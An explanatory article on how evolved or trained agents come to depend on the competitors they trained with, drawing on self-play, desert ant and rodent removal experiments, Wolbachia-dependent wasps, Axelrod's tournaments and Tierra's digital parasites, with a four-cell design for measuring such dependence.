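# How evolved agents come to depend on the competitors they trained with

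## What it means to depend on a competitor

An agent has an acquired dependence on a competitor if it evolved or learned beside that competitor and its performance now drops more in the competitor's absence than that of a comparable agent that never had one. An agent is anything that acts and whose performance can be measured, such as an animal, a program or a robot's controller. A competitor (also called a rival or, in games, an opponent) is another agent whose gain tends to be the first agent's loss. Removing a competitor sometimes makes the remaining agent do worse, even though it frees the food or winnings the competitor was taking and so should help. Examples appear under several names in ecology, artificial life, game theory, economics and machine learning, and the experiments vary considerably in what they can establish.

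### Selection, learning and self-play

Evolution by selection requires only replication, variation, and differential fitness, which means that some variants leave more copies than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, takes this list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. None of the requirements involves DNA, so evolution can run inside a computer. The computer copies a data structure that serves as a genome, alters a few of its elements at random, and keeps some of the copies. Often the choice depends on a fitness function, an automatic score that the experimenter writes, such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls over. Other experimenters write no explicit score and let digital organisms compete for memory and processor time.

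Reinforcement learning, like evolution, retains whatever scored well under the conditions that happened to hold during training. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, it uses to choose actions based on its observations. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

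In coevolution, two or more populations or learners adapt at the same time, and each is part of the others' environment. Predators and prey coevolve, as do parasites and hosts. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that adapt together. They count two parties as coevolving only if both change and each one's changes keep shaping the other's, which excludes two programs that only exchange messages.

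Self-play is the most common form of competitive training in machine learning. An agent trains against copies of itself, or against another agent that is learning at the same time. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of systems that combine neural networks with tree search, self-play is attractive because the learner always meets an opponent of comparable skill that changes as training goes on. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the routine used in practice, in which one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. Self-play and coevolution overlap but are not the same. Zong and colleagues point out that when a learner uses self-play against stored older versions of itself, it may be the only party changing.

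The drone paper also describes two well-known weaknesses of the method. The first is competitive overfitting, in which a policy fits its training opponent so closely that it does worse against others. The second is that agents forget how to beat earlier opponents. A common remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents and draw from it, choosing the harder ones more often. This widens the range of rivals an agent meets, but the agent still never trains without an opponent.

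### Why a score taken beside the competitor is not enough

Suppose a robot competes with a rival to collect items buried in an arena, and its score is the fraction of items it collects before time runs out. One robot has learned to search the ground systematically. Another, tested separately in the same arena, has learned to follow its rival and snatch whatever the rival digs up. Both might collect 80 per cent of the items while the rival is present. Without the rival, the first robot can carry on searching, but the second has nobody to follow. A robot's score with the rival present is therefore compatible with any score without it, and repeating the match a thousand times with the rival present would not narrow the range.

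Game theory has the same gap in its central definitions. A best response, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, is

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

which picks out the strategy πᵢ that gives player i the highest payoff uᵢ while everyone else's strategies, π₋ᵢ, stay as they are. The others appear in the formula as a given. A strategy can be the best possible reply to one rival and worthless against the next. A Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, has the same limit: it rules out a gain for any player who changes strategy alone, and it puts no condition on what happens when a player leaves the game.

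Training tends to widen the gap between how well an agent does with its rival and how well it does alone. If the rival is there in every generation, a mutation that ruins the agent's ability to cope alone doesn't lower its fitness, while one that exploits the rival raises it. Evolution has no foresight, so it doesn't favour the sturdier solution. The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues gathered include a class in which an experimenter wrote a sensible-looking fitness function and evolution maximised it in a way nobody wanted. A fitness function that counts only matches with the rival present can easily produce dependence in the same way, because it rewards nothing else.

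When the rival is adapting too, the score also measures the agent against a changing standard. Two agents that each win half their matches may both be improving, or both getting worse. Zong and colleagues warn that higher task success can hide exploitative behaviour, and they list partner overfitting among the ways coevolving systems may fail. They advise supplementing fixed benchmarks with cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from outside their current training match, and with ablations. An ablation removes or disables one part of a system to see what changes. Researchers mostly ablate components inside a network, but they can also ablate the competitor, since it is part of the system.

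### The four-cell design

In a removal test, the experimenter freezes a finished agent so that it can no longer learn, then measures its performance with the competitor present and with it absent or inactive. A lower score without the competitor suggests dependence, but the drop may have nothing to do with the agent's history. In the invented arena, the rival uncovers some items that it fails to pick up, so any robot would find slightly more with the rival around.

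Separating the two explanations requires an otherwise comparable agent that trained alone. J denotes performance, R the agent that trained with competitor c, S the agent that trained alone, and 0 the absence of any competitor. Testing each agent with c and with no competitor gives four cells. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Agent | Score with the competitor | Score without it | Loss on removal |
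|---|---|---|---|
| R, trained with the competitor | J(R,c) = 0.80 | J(R,0) = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| S, trained alone | J(S,c) = 0.60 | J(S,0) = 0.55 | 0.05 |

Acquired dependence is R's loss on removal minus S's loss on removal:

acquired dependence = [J(R,c) − J(R,0)] − [J(S,c) − J(S,0)]

With these numbers, the difference is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. A robot that had never lived beside the rival would lose 0.05 when the rival left. The remaining 0.45 of R's loss comes from having been raised with the rival.

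The subtraction can also show dependence when R's score does not fall. Suppose that S improves, as one would expect, from 0.60 to 0.75 when the rival leaves, while R stays at 0.80. R's acquired dependence is then 0 − (−0.15) = 0.15, because it missed a gain that an agent without its history could make.

There is a catch, which a rearrangement of the formula brings out:

acquired dependence = [J(R,c) + J(S,0)] − [J(R,0) + J(S,c)]

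The first bracket now contains both agents' scores in the conditions they trained in, and the second contains their scores in unfamiliar conditions. So the figure can be large because R does badly alone, or because S does badly against a rival it has never met. Suppose R scored 0.80 with a rival and 0.75 alone, while S scored 0.30 with a rival and 0.55 alone (invented numbers again). Acquired dependence would be 0.05 − (−0.25) = 0.30, but only 0.05 of that would come from R doing worse alone. Anyone quoting the single figure should give the four scores with it.

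Some practical conditions decide whether the comparison means anything:

- The score must make sense without a competitor. Items collected, distance walked and eggs laid all do; a win rate doesn't.
- Both agents must face the same competitor, frozen, since one that keeps learning during the test would be a different competitor by the end.
- R and S need equal amounts of training, and enough independent runs of each to show how much the result owes to luck.
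- "Without" needs a definition. An agent whose inputs include the rival's position may break down because those inputs have gone blank, which says little about whether it needs the rival's behaviour. A motionless dummy keeps the inputs alive but is a strange sight in its own right, so it is worth running both versions.

A further comparison helps when R's training differed from S's in more than the presence of a rival. Coevolution also adds computation, a second population and a schedule of matches. A sham control is a run that keeps all of these but uses a partner that cannot change. Comparing R with an agent from a sham run separates the effect of a partner that adapts from the effect of having a partner at all.

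### Learning, running and decay

People who say that an agent needs its competitor may mean that it needed the competitor in order to learn, that it needs the competitor in order to work now, or that its descendants will lose the skill if the competitor remains absent. These claims are independent, but people often use evidence for one to support another.

To test the claim about learning, the experimenter retrains the agents from scratch without the competitor and sees whether the same skill appears. Zong and colleagues collected related comparisons from published papers that trained the same underlying model once against a static or frozen counterpart and once against an evolving one, with the same evaluation for both. They found that the evolving counterpart improved performance in most settings, with gains that shrank as training approached a plateau. This is evidence that an adapting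 partner helps agents learn, but it doesn't show whether the finished agents still depend on the partner, since a skill learned through competition may persist after the rival is removed.

The removal test, ideally in its four-cell form, shows whether an agent currently needs the competitor in order to function. The agent must not learn during the test, or it could adapt to the competitor's absence before the experimenter finishes measuring.

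Decay takes longer to observe, because the population has to go on reproducing without the competitor while the experimenter tests descendants at intervals, perhaps by bringing the old competitor back. Once selection stops favouring a trait, mutations that damage it can accumulate. An agent can therefore pass a removal test even if its descendants lose the ability hundreds of generations later. That loss would reflect what maintains the trait in the population, and wouldn't show that the original agent was dependent.

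A replacement test swaps the agent's training competitor for one it did not train with. Machine learning researchers usually do this through cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. The result is more informative when read with that of the removal test. An agent that fails alone but copes with unfamiliar competitors needs a competitor, though not a particular one. An agent that does well alone but badly against unfamiliar competitors has overfitted to its training partner but does not need that partner to be present.

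Retraining can also test whether the dependence is reversible. The experimenter lets the finished agent continue learning without the competitor, rather than starting from scratch, and checks whether its score recovers. Even if it does, the agent was still dependent before the extra training, and it would stay dependent if deployed with its learning switched off.

None of these tests shows how the agent uses its rival. To find out, researchers use post-hoc analysis, the study of a system's behaviour, code or network components after training has ended. In the invented arena, the four scores give only a hint of how the robot uses its rival, but a recording of the robot's path would settle the question within minutes.

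### Desert ants after the rodents had gone

Biologists ran removal experiments long before anyone trained agents by self-play. In the Sonoran Desert of Arizona, ants and rodents both live on the seeds of annual plants and compete for them. When experimenters removed either group, the other became more numerous in the short term. Davidson, Inouye and Brown (1984) reported the effects of longer removal in *Granivory in a Desert Ecosystem*.

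The researchers began in 1973 with circular plots of about 0.1 hectare, two for each of four treatments. They poisoned the harvester ants on one pair of plots, at the nest entrances, twice a year. They trapped out the rodents on a second pair, which they enclosed with a fine wire mesh fence about 90 centimetres high that extended 15 centimetres below ground. They removed both groups from a third pair and left the fourth unchanged. They then counted ant colonies at intervals from October 1974 to the summer of 1977. Ants of the genus *Pheidole* made up most of the colonies.

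Ant colonies on the rodent-free plots increased relative to the untouched plots between October 1974 and September 1975 (P = 0.037), as expected after the loss of a competitor. Between May 1975 and July 1977 they declined relative to the untouched plots (P = 0.036). An experimenter who had stopped after the first year would have reported that ants do better without rodents. Anyone designing a removal test therefore has to consider how long to keep the competitor away, at least when the competitor affects something that changes slowly.

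The vegetation was the part that changed slowly here. Rodents prefer large seeds, while ants take mainly small ones. Large-seeded annuals are also the stronger competitors for ground and water, so when rodents eat their seeds, more of the small-seeded plants that feed the ants can grow. In March 1980 Davidson and colleagues counted winter annuals in squares of 400 square centimetres. Where ants were present, the two plots with rodents averaged about 149 and 348 small-seeded plants per square, and the two without rodents averaged about 33 and 22. Large-seeded plants were more numerous without rodents, averaging about 177 and 97 per square, compared with about 94 and 39 with them. A separate thinning experiment supported this explanation. Small-seeded plants germinated and survived better after researchers thinned out the large-seeded ones, but thinning the small-seeded plants had no detectable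 effect on the large-seeded ones.

This also explains why the ants did not help the rodents in the same way. Removing ants favours the small-seeded plants, which are too weak to displace the large-seeded ones. Rodent numbers stayed higher on the ant-free plots than on the untouched plots throughout the counts.

The timing of the declines is a weakness in the evidence. The ants were already declining by 1977, but a plant census that year found no significant loss of small-seeded plants. The loss became detectable only in 1980. Davidson and colleagues suggest that ants, which don't dig up buried seed, would run short of food at the surface while the soil still held a reserve. They add that the 1977 census covered only half as many squares per plot. Their explanation is plausible but remains an inference. Two plots per treatment are also too few for strong tests of trends over time.

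The experiment's four treatments cross the presence of ants with the presence of rodents. Unlike the four-cell design, they don't vary the history of the ants, all of which came from populations that had long lived beside rodents. The row for S is therefore missing, so the experiment can't distinguish acquired dependence from help that any seed-eating ant would have received. The help came through the plants, which suggests the latter. Ants newly arrived from a desert without rodents would presumably find the same shortage of small seeds, so the loss would appear in both rows and cancel out, like the 0.05 in the invented arena.

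Other continents offer a rough substitute for the missing row, but the evidence from them is mixed. Harvester ants are scarce in the Monte desert of Argentina, and Mares and Rosenzweig, whom Davidson and colleagues cite, attributed this to the extinction of the marsupials that once ate seeds there. Small seed-eating mammals are also unimportant in the Australian deserts, yet harvester ants there are at least as diverse as in comparable North American deserts, possibly because birds fill the mammals' role. The Sonoran pattern may not hold even elsewhere in Arizona. Davidson, Samson and Inouye (1985), in *Granivory in the Chihuahuan desert*, compared the Sonoran results with those of similar experiments in the Chihuahuan Desert and concluded that climate and seasonality can alter the structure and strength of such interactions.

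### A wasp that cannot make eggs without its bacteria

The second biological case is an organism's dependence on *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects and other invertebrates and pass from mother to offspring. They are parasites or symbionts rather than competitors in the narrow sense, because they and their host don't compete for the same thing. However, they often spread at the host's expense. Many strains cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which infected males don't reproduce successfully with females that lack the same strain, so uninfected females leave fewer offspring. Most arthropods that lose their *Wolbachia* can still develop and reproduce.

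Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, found an exception in *Asobara tabida*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. Every wasp they examined, from 13 populations, carried *Wolbachia*. When they cleared the infection with antibiotics, the females produced no mature eggs. Cured and infected wasps did not differ in anything else they measured, including male fertility, size and locomotor activity.

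The antibiotic itself does not seem to have done the damage. Dedeine and colleagues also treated a closely related wasp, *Asobara citri*, which carries no *Wolbachia*, and its egg production did not suffer. They also found that the number of eggs a female *A. tabida* produced was related to the density of bacteria in her body, which a toxic side effect of the drug would not readily explain.

In a later paper, *Intra-Individual Coexistence of a Wolbachia Strain Required for Host Oogenesis* (2004), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues from the same group measured the loss in a line of wasps from Pierrefeu in France. Fifteen infected females carried an average of 254 eggs each, while twenty-one cured females of the same line carried none. The paper also added evidence that the drug itself did not cause the loss. A low dose removed only some of the bacteria, and 22 per cent of the females given it were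 sterile, against 19 per cent of untreated females, a difference well within chance.

The low doses also made it possible to test whether one strain of *Wolbachia* could replace another. Each wasp normally carries three strains. Females that kept only wAtab3 produced the full number of eggs, while all eight females that had lost wAtab3 but kept another strain were sterile. The wasp needs this particular strain, and closely related ones can't replace it.

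Of the four cells, *A. tabida* fills the two for R, with 254 eggs with the partner and 0 without it. *A. citri* serves as a control for the removal procedure and loosely fills J(S,0), since it has no bacteria and makes eggs. J(S,c) is empty because filling it would mean infecting *A. citri* with *Wolbachia*. This gap matters little here, because the two losses would cancel only if infection raised the egg count of *A. citri* by about 250, and there is no reason to expect that. A larger problem is that *A. citri* is another species, whose history differs from that of *A. tabida* in many ways besides the bacteria.

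The wasp also shows why it is useful to distinguish running from learning and decay. *A. tabida* clearly needs the bacteria now, but its ancestors are far less likely to have needed them to evolve eggs, since a close relative manages without them. Dedeine and colleagues interpret the case as a shift from optional to obligatory symbiosis, though in 2004 they still described how that shift happened as an open question. No one can observe what happens to *A. tabida* over many generations without *Wolbachia*, because a line cured of the bacteria ends with its first females.

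Long association with *Wolbachia* doesn't determine how much a wasp depends on it. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* reports that cured females of a Canadian strain of *A. tabida* still produce a few eggs, which abort. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2009) studied another relative, *Asobara japonica*, in *A new case of Wolbachia dependence in the genus Asobara*. Cured females of this species still make eggs, but the wasp depends on the bacteria in a different way, because they induce reproduction without males.

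## A strategy in Axelrod's tournaments that declined with its victims

Anyone with the code can rerun a computer tournament after removing, adding or multiplying an entrant, which is impossible with the history of a desert or a wasp. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program called HARRINGTON finished eighth in the second, with much of its score coming from weaker entries. When Axelrod simulated later generations, in which successful programs multiplied and unsuccessful ones dwindled, HARRINGTON spread at first and then died out.

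### The game and the entrant

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod used these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Repeating the game lets each player respond to what the other did earlier. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport's entry, TIT FOR TAT, won the first tournament. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.

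The 62 entrants to the second tournament could study the results of the first before writing their rules (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). RANDOM, a rule that cooperates half the time, brought the field to 63. Each pair played five games averaging 151 moves, so unbroken mutual cooperation would score 453 points in a game of average length. TIT FOR TAT won again, averaging 434.7 points a game. Fourteen of the top fifteen rules were "nice", Axelrod's word for a rule that never defects first. The exception was HARRINGTON, which averaged 425.5.

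Paul Harrington based his rule on TIT FOR TAT and added a test of whether the other player would retaliate against defections. It defects on move 37 and with increasing probability after that, but it stops these random defections if the other player defects immediately after one of them.

In Axelrod's table of pairwise scores, HARRINGTON scored between 500 and 600 against eleven rules, well above the 453 points that two rules earn by always cooperating with each other. Each of the eleven scored between 300 and 400 against it. One of them was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after two defections in a row. HARRINGTON scored less than 453 against TIT FOR TAT, which retaliates at once. TIT FOR TAT never scored above 453 against any rule.

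### A thousand simulated generations

Axelrod then treated the tournament as the first generation of a population in which every rule was equally common. A rule's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its average score, and the average gives more weight to opponents that are more common:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) · fᵢ(t) / f̄(t), with fᵢ(t) = Σⱼ xⱼ(t) V(i|j)

Here xᵢ(t) is rule i's share in generation t, V(i|j) is rule i's score against rule j, and f̄(t) is the average of the fᵢ(t), weighted by share. A rule's share grows when it scores above the population's average. No new rules appear, and existing rules don't change.

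By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranking entries had fallen to half their initial size. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink. HARRINGTON kept growing for about two hundred generations, as did TIT FOR TAT and other successful nice rules. Then it ran short of rules to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. By then, TIT FOR TAT was the most common rule and was still growing the fastest.

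The pairwise scores suggest why HARRINGTON's decline took so long to begin. Eight of its eleven best victims had finished in the middle third of the ranking and only one in the bottom third, so the rules that vanished first were mostly not its best victims.

HARRINGTON depended on its victims, but it did not acquire this dependence in the sense of the four-cell design, because the program at generation 200 was identical to the one Harrington had submitted. Only the people who submitted programs could have learned anything. Axelrod thought that some of them had concluded from the first tournament that forgiving rules do well, and others that there would be forgiving rules to exploit.

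### Three rules by hand

A smaller population shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an exploiter always defects, an exploitable rule always cooperates, and a reciprocator plays TIT FOR TAT, in matches of ten moves. The exploiter gets 5 points on its first move against the reciprocator and 1 on each of the other nine, an average of 1.4. The average points per move are:

| | Against the exploiter | Against the exploitable rule | Against the reciprocator |
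|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Exploitable rule | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reciprocator | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Start with a third of the population of each. The exploiter averages (1.0 + 5.0 + 1.4)/3 = 2.47, the exploitable rule 2.00 and the reciprocator 2.30, and the population as a whole averages 2.26. The exploiter's next share is therefore 0.333 × 2.47/2.26, or 36.5 per cent. Repeating the step gives:

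| Generation | Exploiter | Exploitable rule | Reciprocator | Exploiter's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.47 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 36.5% | 29.6% | 34.0% | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 39.0% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 41.3% | 20.0% | 38.7% | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 38.7% | 16.0% | 45.3% | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 20.6% | 13.5% | 66.0% | 1.80 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 13.8% | 85.8% | 1.90 | 2.99 |

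The exploiter's score falls from the first generation, but its share of the population keeps rising until the fourth, so anyone tracking only the share would notice the decline late.

Unlike HARRINGTON's victims, the exploitable rule survives here. Once exploiters are rare, it scores almost as well as the reciprocator, and its share recovers a little. Suppose a lone exploiter then enters a population of the other two rules, in which a share c is exploitable. It outscores them only if 5c + 1.4(1 − c) > 3, which requires c to exceed 44 per cent.

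The exploiter's decline also depends on the reciprocator. Without the reciprocator, the exploiter would always outscore the exploitable rule and take over the whole population, even as its own score fell towards 1. Losing its victims lowers the exploiter's score, but its share of the population falls only if another rule scores higher.

### Removing the kingmakers

Axelrod noticed another kind of dependence in the first tournament, which had fourteen entries plus RANDOM. Games lasted 200 moves, so full cooperation earned each player 600 points. The eight nice rules took the first eight places and scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended on their games with the other rules. Axelrod called a rule a kingmaker if it did poorly but largely determined which rule won.

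Axelrod's main example was DOWNING, which finished tenth. It estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate after DOWNING cooperates and after it defects, then makes the choice that these estimates suggest will earn it the most points. It initially assumes that the other player is unresponsive, so it defects on the first two moves. TIT FOR TAT's replies led it to estimate that defecting would earn it fewer points than cooperating. Most of the other nice rules' replies led it to the opposite estimate, and those rules scored very poorly against it. GRAASKAMP, which finished ninth, also gave TIT FOR TAT far more points than it gave the other nice rules.

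Each match involves only two fixed programs, so Axelrod's published scores are enough to test the effect of removing programs. The last column below averages the scores from all games except those against GRAASKAMP and DOWNING.

| Rule, in order of finish | Average score | Against GRAASKAMP | Against DOWNING | Average without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | 504.5 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI | 500.4 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
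| NYDEGGER | 485.5 | 433 | 158 | 515 |
| GROFMAN | 481.9 | 376 | 309 | 503 |
| SHUBIK | 480.7 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| STEIN AND RAPOPORT | 477.8 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
| FRIEDMAN | 473.4 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
| DAVIS | 471.8 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

TIT FOR TAT drops from first to eighth. Its own average falls by only 14 points, but the other seven rules each gain between 7 and 34 points. Removing either kingmaker alone also changes the winner. NYDEGGER comes first without DOWNING, and TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI comes first without GRAASKAMP. So TIT FOR TAT's first victory depended on the presence of two entries that did badly. Its rank depended on them more than its play did, since it cooperates just as readily without them.

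Axelrod also found three rules that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which averaged 532 points against the same field. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it finished only 24th. The new field included TESTER, which defects on the first move and, if the other player doesn't retaliate, soon settles into defecting on every second move. TIT FOR TWO TATS retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against TESTER. TIT FOR TWO TATS scored about 225 points less against TESTER than TIT FOR TAT did.

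### Giving some entrants more weight

For the second tournament, Axelrod checked whether TIT FOR TAT's win depended on the mix of entrants. He found that a rule's scores against just five of the others predicted its overall score closely (r = 0.979). He treated each of the five as the representative of a constituency, and whatever their scores could not explain, the residual, as a sixth. To make one constituency five times as large, he calculated

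T′ = T + 4cs,

where T is a rule's original score, s its score against the representative, and c the representative's coefficient in the regression. For the residual constituency, he added four times the residual instead.

TIT FOR TAT won five of the six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, which enlarged the constituency of REVISED STATE TRANSITION. That rule builds a statistical model of its opponent. Robert Leyland's rule misled the model by cooperating early, then exploited REVISED STATE TRANSITION later. Leyland's rule had finished 49th in the actual tournament, with 385.0 points, but it scored 543 against REVISED STATE TRANSITION, where TIT FOR TAT scored 453. With a coefficient of 0.198, the new totals are 385.0 + 4 × 0.198 × 543 = 815 for Leyland's rule and 434.7 + 4 × 0.198 × 453 = 794 for TIT FOR TAT.

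Axelrod considered this strong evidence of robustness. The one defeat shows that TIT FOR TAT's second win depended on rules like REVISED STATE TRANSITION being fairly scarce, although it would still have come first if any one of the other five constituencies had been five times as large. Enlarging a constituency is a different test from removing one. Subtracting cs from the original scores roughly simulates removal. Without TESTER's constituency, TIT FOR TAT and CHAMPION, the original runner-up, are level at 402.2. The six variants also include only the kinds of rules that people had entered.

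### Winning every match and dying out

HARRINGTON declined as its victims disappeared. Other strategies can beat every opponent they meet and still decline, because they score badly against copies of themselves. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a family that Press and Dyson had described shortly before. A zero-determinant strategy looks only at the last round and cooperates with probability p₁ if both players cooperated, p₂ if only it did, p₃ if only the other did, and p₄ if neither did. With the right p₂ and p₃, it can fix the opponent's long-run average payoff at

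[(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / (1 − p₁ + p₄),

whatever the opponent does. P is the payoff for mutual defection (1) and R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3). With p₁ = 0.99 and p₄ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.

Adami and Hintze matched this strategy with Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and otherwise defects. The zero-determinant strategy averages about 2.455 and holds Pavlov to 2, so it wins. But it holds copies of itself to 2 as well, while two Pavlovs cooperate and get 3 each. If z is the zero-determinant strategy's share of the population, the average scores are

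- zero-determinant: 2z + 2.455(1 − z)
- Pavlov: 2z + 3(1 − z)

Pavlov has a higher average for every z below 1, so it drives the other strategy to extinction from any starting mix. Simulations with 1,024 individual agents followed the same course.

Extortionate strategies, a subset of the zero-determinant family, fix the ratio of the two players' gains above the mutual-defection payoff. If the ratio is 3, the extortioner can get up to 3.73 points a round while its opponent gets 1.91. Two extortioners playing each other get 1 each. An extortioner therefore needs opponents that use other strategies, and these become rarer as it spreads. One remedy is to recognise its own kind. Adami and Hintze calculated that a zero-determinant strategy that cooperates with fellow carriers of a tag can displace a rule that always defects, if it starts with more than 20 per cent of the population. They expected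 any advantage from this to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

Some zero-determinant strategies forgive defectors instead of exploiting their opponents. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified these generous strategies in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In all but the smallest populations, they resist replacement by other strategies and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy.

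### Reruns with the original code

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the 63 rules of the second survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got it running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT still had the best average but won only about 63 per cent of the repetitions, so a different random seed could have given Axelrod a different winner. Otto Borufsen's rule, a more elaborate relative of TIT FOR TAT that had originally finished third, won 31 per cent.

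When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament, HARRINGTON moved up from eighth to fifth. CHAMPION fell from second to twelfth, possibly because of a bug in the surviving code, which they corrected. They did not rerun Axelrod's simulation of a thousand generations, so the evidence for HARRINGTON's decline still comes from that simulation.

They also added entrants to the original field, drawn from 209 rules in a modern software library. TIT FOR TAT still came first more often than not, winning 85 per cent of all possible tournaments with one extra entrant, and 72, 61 and 75 per cent with two, three and four. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 63 per cent, because they come from scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which reduces the effect of luck.

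Larger changes to the field did move it out of first place. When Knight and colleagues added the entrants from an earlier tournament of zero-determinant strategies, a generous one came first, TIT FOR TAT fourth and HARRINGTON sixth. With all 209 library rules included, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and machine learning had produced most of the rules above it. Adding the original entries to the library's field did not change the top two, but it moved Omega TFT, a TIT FOR TAT variant, from 12th to third, so the newer rankings also depend on which rules take part.

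Errors had a similar effect. When a player's intended move flipped 1 per cent of the time, TIT FOR TAT lost first place even among the original 63 rules, and Borufsen's rule, which had placed tenth without errors, finished ahead of it. TIT FOR TAT had won when Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that each player would misperceive the other's last move, but that test had a different field and a different kind of error.

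In *A new preprint*, his own account of the work, Knight (2025) takes TIT FOR TAT's resistance to a few newcomers as a sign that the original field suited it unusually well, and concludes that generalising from that tournament "is a mistake". The lost first tournament supports this conclusion, since TIT FOR TAT's lead there disappears when two entries are removed.

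## Digital parasites that cannot copy themselves alone

In Tierra, a system in which programs copy themselves and mutate, some programs came to depend on others. This could not happen in Axelrod's tournaments, where the programs never changed. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions that he had written. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. These were shorter programs that had lost their copying routine and could multiply only by running a neighbour's.

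### A memory full of self-copying programs

Tierra is a virtual computer that exists only as software. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, usually held 60,000 instructions. Each program in the soup has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. Ray could adjust how the length of a turn depended on the length of the program, which let him favour short programs, long ones or neither.

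When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, the system starts deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it executes an instruction that produces an error, so faulty programs tend to die early even though Ray wrote no fitness function. The system also flips bits at random, about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and more often during copying.

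A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it reserves for its offspring. This prevents programs from overwriting each other, which is how they usually win in Core War, a game between hand-written programs in a shared memory. But any program can read and execute any other program's code.

Programs in Tierra find routines by their labels. Two of the language's 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed, and a row of them serves as a label. To call the routine labelled 1100, a program gives the complementary pattern, 0011, and the system searches for the nearest 1100 in the surrounding memory, including memory outside the program.

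### Borrowing a neighbour's copying routine

Ray's original program, the ancestor, finds the labels at its start (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It reserves a block of memory of that length, calls the copying routine labeled 1100, and splits off the finished copy as a separate program.

A single flipped bit can turn the label 1100 into 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. A mutant with this error measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which leaves out the copying routine. The mutation also spoils the label of the mutant's own copying routine, so the mutant presumably has to use a neighbour's routine even to make this first short copy.

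Ray named the short program 0045aaa. It is 44 per cent shorter than the ancestor, 0080aaa, and reproduces as follows:

1. It measures itself and stores its address and its length, 45, in its processor.
2. It reserves 45 instructions' worth of memory for its offspring.
3. It calls the copying routine by giving the pattern 0011. Nothing in its own code matches, so the search continues into neighbouring programs, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions away.
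4. If an ancestor's copying routine lies within that distance, the parasite's processor begins to execute it. The routine copies whatever program the processor's stored address points to, which is the parasite.
5. The routine ends with an instruction to return to the place that called it. The parasite's processor goes back to the parasite's own code and splits off the copy.

The parasite does all this with its own processor time, so it harms the host only by competing for space and time. It competes well wherever Ray's settings favour short programs. But parasites that become too common crowd out the hosts they need. Their calls for a copying routine then fail, the errors move them up the deletion queue, and they die off until the hosts recover. When Ray grew hosts and parasites together with mutation switched off, their numbers rose and fell in cycles like those in predator-prey models.

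### Reading the code and growing the parasite alone

Ray had two kinds of evidence that 0045aaa depended on its hosts. Its code has no copying routine, and it reproduced when he grew it with the ancestor but not when it was alone in memory.

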